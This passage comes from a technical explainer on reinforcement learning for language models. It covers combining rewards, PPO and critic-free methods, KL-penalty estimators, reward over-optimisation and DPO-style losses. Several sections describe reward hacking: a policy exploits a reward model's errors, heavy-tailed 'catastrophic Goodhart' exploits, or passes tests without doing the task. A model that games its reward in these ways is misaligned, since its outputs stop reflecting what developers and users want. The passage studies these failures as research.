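| Average of 12 benchmarks | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains are mostly small and concentrated in the skills the programs checked. They may also be slightly overstated, because the team picked the final 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores.

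A verifiable reward also removes the reward model from the training loop, leaving the policy, the reference model and the critic. The team still trained a general reward model, because the critic worked best when it started from that model's weights. This training took nine hours on eight GPUs at the 8B scale.

Many questions have better and worse answers but no single correct one. For these, a rubric lists several criteria and gives each a weight, and a judge model decides which ones a response meets. If the weights are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 and a response meets the first and last criteria, its reward is 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Rubrics can also include faults, and the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a response a fault's weight for avoiding that fault.

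In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a separate rubric for each prompt. It scored 35.9% on 1,000 held-out conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. A model trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings scored 23.9%, and one whose judge compared each response with a reference answer scored 31.7%. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the test resembled the training. On multiple-choice science questions, rubrics improved on plain ratings by at most 7% in relative terms.

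### Adding rewards together

Because each of these signals is a number, a training program can add them up:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y) - \beta\, u_\theta(x,y)$$

Each $r_i$ is one signal, $w_i$ is its weight, and $u_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, as in the KL penalty. Mu and colleagues use a reward of this form, with a weight of 1 on the reward model's score and fitted weights on the rules. A length penalty also fits, as a term that falls when a response exceeds a limit.

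Good weights can be hard to find, even though the formula is simple. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns 0.5. On a hard problem, the policy gets the right answer 10% of the time if it writes at length and never if it answers briefly. Writing at length then earns 0.1 on average and answering briefly earns 0.5, so training favours short wrong answers. Correctness would need a weight above 5 for training to favour writing at length.

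In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that models often optimise for the easier reward in this way, whatever the weights. They therefore give the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. In the example, a short answer would receive its 0.5 only if it were also correct. Models trained with such conditions did better on the prioritised goal than models trained with a larger weight alone.

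*Safe RLHF* (2023) adjusts the weight during training instead. A cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, and the policy maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the average cost. In practice the reward becomes $r - \mu c$, where $c$ is the cost and $\mu$ is a learned multiplier. $\mu$ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

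The researchers compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the learned multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. However, each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers trying to provoke harmful answers. The limit applies only to the average cost, so nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 would satisfy a limit of zero, because their average is −0.4.

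Adding more reward signals doesn't always help. When the *Tulu 3* team added reward-model scores to the verifiable reward on GSM8K, results were noisier and accuracy was lower than with the verifiable reward alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which mixing verifiable and rubric rewards beat using either alone. In that work, the verifiable rewards covered problems with definite answers and the rubrics covered open-ended questions, so the two signals didn't apply to the same response.

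### Other methods accept the same rewards

PPO can use all these scores because the basic policy gradient requires only that the reward be a number, and adding clipping and a critic doesn't change that. Wolfe writes in *GRPO++* that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in where the reward comes from, and that either can use PPO, REINFORCE or another reinforcement-learning algorithm. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient with a simple baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

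Some methods that accept any score don't use a policy gradient. In rejection sampling, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and supervised training makes that response more likely. *Llama 2* used only rejection sampling through the fourth of its five main RLHF versions, then applied PPO to the result. Meta could therefore use its two reward models, and the rule that combined them, with either method.

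A safety constraint doesn't require PPO either. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses the problem from *Safe RLHF* with a version of DPO. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO as another method that handles the constraint with supervised learning. That paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates text.

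*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) goes further and feeds scores, some of them from programs, to DPO itself. Together these works pair much the same kinds of reward with quite different training methods:

| Reward | Work | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models joined by a rule | *Llama 2* | Rejection sampling, then PPO |
| Reward model plus rules | Mu and colleagues | PPO |
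| Answer and constraint checkers | *Tulu 3* | PPO |
| Rubrics | Gunjal and colleagues | GRPO |
| Correctness plus a length limit | Liu and colleagues | GRPO and a variant of it |
| Checklists, partly checked by programs | *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | DPO |

### Turning scores into pairs

To make pairs for DPO, the checklist researchers sampled two responses to each of 130,000 instructions. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. When a program could check an item exactly, the researchers averaged its result with the judge's score. They labeled the response with the higher weighted average as preferred. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO on these pairs raised the score on InFoBench, a test of detailed instruction-following, from 78.1 to 84.1, and the average on IFEval from 77.3 to 78.6. DPO on pairs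 chosen by a leading reward model gave 82.0 on InFoBench and 76.0 on IFEval, so the source of the scores affected the results even though the loss was the same.

Ranking does lose information about how far apart two scores are. Scores of 90 and 85 produce the same kind of pair as 90 and 10, and DPO initially pushes equally hard on both. Developers can recover some of this information. The checklist researchers kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. *Llama 2* added a margin to its reward model's loss so that the two scores in a pair with a clear winner had to end up further apart, and a preference loss on the policy could include a similar margin.

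Ties are harder to turn into pairs. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time and the reward is pass or fail, two samples tie 82% of the time and yield no pair. Even with eight samples, all eight get the same reward 43% of the time. At a 50% success rate, all eight match less than 1% of the time, so ranking wastes the most data on problems that are very easy or very hard for the policy.

Critic-free methods can lose the same information. When every response in a group earns the same reward, each one matches the group average, so its advantage is zero. GRPO can also lose the size of a difference, because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Liu and colleagues give the example of two responses scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. Their variant, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before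 adding them, which doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41. In mathematics training with a length limit, GDPO raised accuracy on competition problems by up to 6.3% over GRPO and kept more responses short.

PPO avoids both losses because its baseline is the critic's forecast rather than a comparison with other samples. If the critic expected a reward of 0.6 and every response earned 1, every response would have a positive advantage, and a reward of 2 would give a larger one. This benefit comes from the critic, so it depends on how accurate the critic's forecasts are. Dropping GRPO's division by the spread also restores the size of the difference in the two-response example, although Liu and colleagues found that this change alone didn't improve training.

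### Rewards in the middle of a response

The rewards discussed so far are given for a finished response, but some come earlier, such as a check on each line of a proof or a test result after each turn of a coding agent. PPO can use these rewards unchanged because GAE accepts a reward at every token. Ordinary RLHF uses these per-token rewards for the KL penalty. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with REINFORCE leave-one-out, a critic-free method that sums the penalty over the whole response and gives every token the same advantage.

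Suppose a coding agent takes three turns, and a test after each turn pays 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The agent passes, fails and passes. The critic's forecasts of the reward still to come are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4:

| Turn | Reward | Same advantage for all turns | PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | PPO, $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 |
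| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

With one advantage for the whole response, training reinforces the failed second turn as strongly as the others. PPO with $\lambda$ at 1 gives that turn very little credit, and with $\lambda$ at 0 it makes the turn less likely. A preference loss on whole responses does not separate the turns either. To do so, it would need pairs that share a beginning and split at the failed turn.

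Critic-free methods can also credit each turn separately, by adding up only the rewards that come after it and subtracting the average that other responses earned from the same turn onwards. If those averages were also 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the results would match the column for $\lambda = 1$. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) proposes one such method, T²-GRPO, for agents in caregiving tasks. The paper criticises GDPO for adding the rewards from all turns into one total before normalising them, and notes that GDPO can give an unsafe run a positive advantage if the run's other rewards are high enough.

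The reply's weak point is that it relies on averaging rewards across agents. By the third turn, one agent may have a nearly finished program and another a broken one, so the other agents' later rewards are a poor guide to what a given agent should expect. The estimate stays correct on average but becomes noisier. A critic can adjust its forecast to what that agent has done, which gives PPO a benefit over averaging if the forecast is accurate. A fair test would give PPO and a method like T²-GRPO the same turn-by-turn rewards and change only how they compute advantages.

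## What the KL penalty protects against, and when it can go

Another common argument for PPO is that its KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, where the reward is most reliable, but critic-free methods can apply the same penalty. The penalty is also the reason for keeping a reference model in the training loop. Many developers now train reasoning models without one, and whether they lose anything depends on what the penalty does.

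### The policy that maximises the penalised objective

For a single prompt, the penalised objective has an exact solution. It is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective in place of the reward leaves

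$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the policy equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) presents this result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that take a series of actions. DPO builds its loss from the same solution.

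Suppose the reference model gives a common response a probability of 0.9 and a rare one 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 2:

| $\beta$ | Factor on the rare response, $e^{2/\beta}$ | Its probability in the best policy | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | above 0.999 | 2.30 |
| No penalty | – | 1 | 2.30 |

How much the odds between two responses shift from the reference model depends on the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a typical value for PPO, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The penalty therefore does little to suppress a response that the reference model writes 1% of the time. It strongly suppresses only text that the reference model would almost never write. For example, a response with a reference probability of $e^{-100}$ would need a reward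 advantage of about 10 to become likely.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which describes how to update a belief on evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight. In this reading, the penalty preserves variety because two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the highest-scoring response, even if another scores nearly as well, and even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training on a reward alone made text less fluent or less varied.

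"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises a reward. The paper cites generative distributional control as evidence. This method also brings a model closer to a target distribution, but it reduces a different divergence and gets comparable results without being equivalent to reinforcement learning. On this view, developers first choose a target and then an algorithm for approaching it, and PPO is only one such algorithm. However, the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing $\beta$, and it doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

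### Clipping limits each update, not total drift

PPO's clipping limits change relative to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is updated with every batch. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with probability 0.10 can reach 0.12 after one batch, 0.144 after two, and about 0.89 after twelve, even though every update stays within the limit. The KL penalty always compares the token's probability with the original 0.10, so it grows as the probability rises. At 0.89, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for that token is 0.22.

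Even without a KL penalty, clipping slows the policy's drift from the starting model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained most of their policies using PPO without the penalty. The KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and they note that it would have grown much faster without PPO's limit on each update.

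### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward. The standard version of GRPO instead adds it to the loss, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This choice can change which penalty the program applies, or whether it applies one at all.

Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean averaging over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the text they sampled. Three common estimators, k1, k2 and k3, need only the two models' probabilities for each sampled token:

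$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The reference model gives token A a probability of 0.2 and token B 0.8, while the policy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The true KL divergence is 0.105. Its gradient, for a single weight that sets the log-odds of A, is 0.235. The last column shows the average gradient that a program gets by using each estimator as a loss and differentiating it:

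| Estimator | Value if the policy samples A | Value if it samples B | Average value | Average gradient as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.69 | −0.29 | 0.105 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.121 | 0.235 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.200 |

k3 is popular because it is correct on average and less noisy than k1, but its gradient is wrong. k2 overstates the divergence here and yet has the right gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why. The policy's weights affect the KL divergence in two ways: they change the log-ratio of each response, and they change how often the policy writes that response. Differentiating the estimate captures only the change in the log-ratio. With k1 that part averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline does, so the supposed penalty adds noise and restrains nothing.

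With k3, the program follows the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. This also pulls the policy towards the reference model, but the best policy is different once there is a reward. In the earlier example, the rare response would get a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.45 at $\beta = 1$, and 0.91 instead of more than 0.999 at $\beta = 0.2$. The error can therefore make the penalty weaker or stronger than the developer intended.

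Losses that handle each token separately also ignore how a token changes the text that follows it, and so the penalties on later tokens. PPO usually avoids this by putting the penalties in the reward, so that with $\lambda = 1$, GAE includes all later penalties in each token's advantage. Critic-free methods can do the same by putting k1 in the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that k1 gives an unbiased gradient when it is in the reward, but a gradient that averages zero when it is in the loss.

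The effect of these errors depends on how far the policy is from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. With k1 as a loss, the policy drifted furthest from the reference model to reach a given reward, whatever the value of $\beta$. The k3 loss and the correct gradient gave similar results, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference model, where the choice between them makes little difference. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two models started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while the k3 loss made little progress. Counting later penalties against each token reduced the divergence even faster.

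According to Tang and Munos, these errors may affect the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct and the published pseudocode for GRPO, among others. An experiment that finds no benefit from a KL penalty may therefore have tested a faulty one. Noise is a separate problem. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces it by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position instead of relying on the sampled token, while keeping the gradient estimate unbiased.

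### How far a policy can follow an imperfect reward

A correctly implemented penalty is useful only if drifting does harm. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisation policies with different values of $\beta$ against an early version of their reward model. Labellers then compared the results with human-written summaries. As the penalty weakened, the labellers' preference for the policies' summaries rose at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

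Measuring the whole curve this way takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on a proxy's scores and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, it followed

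$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, while the gold score is back at its starting value at $d = e^{a/b}$. If the formula holds that far, the whole gain has disappeared once the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak, whatever the two constants are.

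Larger proxy models had a lower $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise more.

The same experiments give reason to doubt that the penalty is needed. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, an effect the researchers compare to early stopping. On this evidence, a developer could train without a penalty, stop at the right divergence and get an equally good model. The developer would still need a reference model to measure the divergence, but only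 for occasional checks instead of on every batch.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. The gold model was also a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. Early stopping also needs a reliable sign of when to stop, and outside such an experiment there is no gold score to provide one. A penalty slows the drift even if nobody is checking. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold, but argues that they can still be worth using because developers usually don't want a model to maximise the reward without limit.

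Over-optimisation also occurs without PPO or a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula has half the error of a quadratic curve.

Collecting fresh comparisons deals with the reward's errors more directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into $k$ stages, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. They assume that $a$ and $b$ stay the same across stages and that the distances $d$ add up, and they did not test the prediction.

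### When a small divergence hides a large error

The penalty can also fail at very small KL distances if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the error. If the error is light-tailed, the chance that it exceeds $t$ falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as $e^{-t}$. If it is heavy-tailed, that chance falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as $1/t^3$.

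To exploit an error, a policy can copy the reference model nearly all the time and occasionally write a response that the reward model vastly overrates. Each policy below gains 10 in average reward this way:

| Error exploited | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, heavy tail | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000, heavy tail | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
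| 1,000, light tail | $e^{-1{,}000}$ | 1% | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000, light tail | $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With a light tail, the gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), however large the error is. With a heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks toward zero as the errors grow. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy with a one-in-100,000 exploit receives a penalty of 0.00003 for a gain of 10. Its other responses are no better than before, so average quality has hardly changed.

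Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where such a policy has a huge reward but no more true quality than the reference model. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's average quality grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero.

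The main reply is that the proof shows such policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also make this point, and think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training. Bounding the reward rules out the failure. If no error could exceed 5, the 1% policy in the table would gain at most 0.05. But bounding can be harmful when the true outcomes are heavy-tailed, as profits from trading shares are. An agent with a capped reward would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

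The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most results looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for overrated text found nothing worth exploiting. If a language model wrote the best sequence from that search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by 13.35 nats and its average reward by only about 0.026. The researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and other reward models may behave differently.

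If reward models are light-tailed, the optimistic theorem seems to contradict the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think over-optimisation occurs because the reward model's errors aren't independent of quality. Responses that a reward model overrates may have features that people dislike, such as padding, so optimising for those features lowers quality. In that case, even light tails offer no guarantee, and the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

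### Why reasoning training often drops the penalty

Lambert writes that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved from learned rewards to verifiable ones, and that many reasoning programs turn them off. DAPO, a 2025 paper on a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the penalty serves no purpose when a model is learning long reasoning, because the model has to move far from where it began, whereas RLHF tries to change a model's behaviour without moving it far.

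Long responses strengthen this argument. PPO adds up the penalty over all tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the log-ratio averages 0.05 per token and $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.05 for a 100-token answer. For a 5,000-token chain of reasoning it is 2.5, which is more than the reward of 1 that a correct answer might receive. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001, a value that Tang and Munos used for mathematics, reduces the penalty to 0.25. Long responses are therefore a better reason to weaken the penalty than to remove it.

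Verifiable rewards also remove one of the two purposes that Stiennon and colleagues gave for the penalty. Without a reward model, the policy doesn't have to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training, and an answer that passes a sound check is correct however unusual it looks. But if a program can pass the tests without doing the task, the policy can exploit that just as it exploits a reward model.

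The penalty's other purpose, avoiding collapse, remains. Suppose two solutions are correct and both earn a reward of 1. The penalised optimum keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. Without a penalty, a policy that writes only one of them scores as well as a policy that writes both. Losing that variety matters little if users need one correct answer, but it matters more in creative or conversational work.

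Cost is a minor consideration, since the reference model takes far less memory and computation than the critic.

PPO doesn't need the penalty to train stably either. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics using PPO with no KL penalty in the reward or the loss. They took only one gradient step on each batch of 1,024 responses, so the probability ratios were still 1 and clipping had no effect. Earlier runs with 2 to 16 steps per batch had become unstable, with the policy's outputs either losing their randomness or growing steadily more random. Small, low-noise updates were enough to keep training stable for hundreds of steps.

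The same researchers also show what can happen when the reward is learned. They froze a trained critic and used its prediction of correctness as the reward. The critic gave longer responses lower scores even when the problem and the outcome were the same. A policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. When they corrected the score for length, the policy at first outperformed one trained on true labels but then lost the gain, a pattern much like the curves that Gao and colleagues had measured.

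Li and colleagues fixed this without a KL penalty. They converted the corrected score to a pass or a fail, using a threshold that agreed with the true answers on 93.4% of a calibration set. Raising the score of a passing response then brought no extra reward. The resulting policy matched one trained with PPO on true labels. This result fits Kwa and colleagues' point about bounded rewards, although it comes from one small model and one subject. None of the runs Li and colleagues compared used a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether a penalty would have worked as well.

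### Moving the reference model during training

Developers don't have to choose between a fixed reference model and none. One option is to reset it, by copying the current policy into the reference model at intervals. The solution of the penalised objective gives the effect. If each stage reaches its optimum, every reset multiplies the probabilities by the same exponential again, so after $k$ stages

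$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

That is the policy a single run would reach with $\beta/k$. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the rare response would have a probability of 0.45 after one stage, 0.86 after two and 0.98 after three. Resets therefore divide the drift into steps without limiting its total, and developers can check the model between steps.

They can also replace the reward model at each reset, so the exponent contains the sum of the different rewards. Mistakes that differ between reward models then partly cancel, but mistakes common to all of them keep adding up.

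Averaging changes the reference model more gradually than resets do. After each update, the program might set the reference model's weights to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the policy's. The reference then trails the policy by roughly 100 updates, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves away from its recent versions, much as clipping does over a single batch. Xu and colleagues used an averaged reference in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). Resets and averaging both allow more drift, but neither saves hardware, because the reference model stays in memory.

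### Skills outside the training prompts

The KL penalty measures drift only on the prompts that developers use for reinforcement learning. A policy can stay close to the reference model on chat requests and still get worse at translation, if no prompt asks for a translation. This is why Ouyang and colleagues mixed next-token training into InstructGPT's PPO updates, which amounts to adding a term to the objective:

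$$J(\theta) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{pre}}$ is the text from the model's original training and $\eta$ sets how much weight it gets. They also tried raising the KL coefficient instead, but that lowered the reward much more and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks. A suitable $\eta$ restored them with little loss of reward. The added term needs the original text and some extra computation, but no reference model, so developers can keep it after they drop the KL penalty.

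## Preference losses that drop the reward model, the critic and the reference model

The exact solution of the penalised objective also makes it possible to train on preference pairs without generating or scoring any text. DPO uses two of the four networks, the policy and the reference model. SimPO, CPO and ORPO use only the policy.

### Deriving DPO

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from that solution, solved for the reward: $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the best policy to the reference model, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term looks like an obstacle, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

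$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The last step is to put this difference into the loss for training a reward model, with the policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$. If $u_\theta(y)$ stands for a response's log-ratio, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the loss is

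$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,u_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,u_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,u_\theta(y)$, known as the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an implicit reward can match any Bradley-Terry reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Such a term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so the replacement loses no generality.

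The gradient shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The sigmoid in front is a weight, close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response and close to 0 when it is much higher for the preferred one. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model's text could degenerate.

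### What still has to run

DPO needs no critic because there is no sampled reward to forecast. Its loss is a function of stored text and can be differentiated directly. DPO still uses a reference model, but neither that model nor the dataset changes, so the reference log-probabilities can be computed once, before training. For 100,000 pairs that is 200,000 numbers, under a megabyte, and the reference model can then be removed from the GPUs. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) points out that DPO would then need no more memory than a reference-free loss, though most implementations don't work this way. In a single pass over the data, precomputing saves memory but not arithmetic, since each response still goes through the reference model once.

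Regrouping the terms inside DPO's sigmoid shows what the reference model contributes:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The second term is a fixed offset for each pair. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the policy can lower the loss by favouring that response somewhat less than the reference does. Reference-free losses have to replace this offset or omit it.

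### IPO and KTO change an assumption each

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, observe that DPO avoids a separate reward model but still relies on replacing comparisons with a score for each response. If everyone prefers one response to another, Bradley-Terry can only express this as an infinite gap between their scores. DPO's loss therefore keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO aims at a finite gap instead:

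$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(u_\theta(y_w) - u_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

With $\tau$ at 0.1, the target is 5, so the loss widens a gap of 3 and narrows a gap of 7.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) drops the assumption that feedback comes in pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrow from prospect theory, the account by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Each response needs only a label of good or bad. With $u$ for the log-ratio between policy and reference model, and $z_0$ for the KL divergence between them, the loss for one response is

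$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(u-z_0))\big]\ \text{if good}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-u))\big]\ \text{if bad}$$

The separate weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ help when one label is much rarer than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when its training data was DPO's pairs split into single responses. They also report that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. KTO has a practical advantage because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easier to collect than comparisons, but it still needs every network that DPO needs. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual and also keeps a fixed reference model.

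### Three losses without a reference model

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token and gives every pair the same margin $\gamma$. With $\ell(y)$ for the log-probability of a whole response under the policy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\ell(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \beta\,\frac{\ell(y_l)}{|y_l|} - \gamma\right)\right]$$

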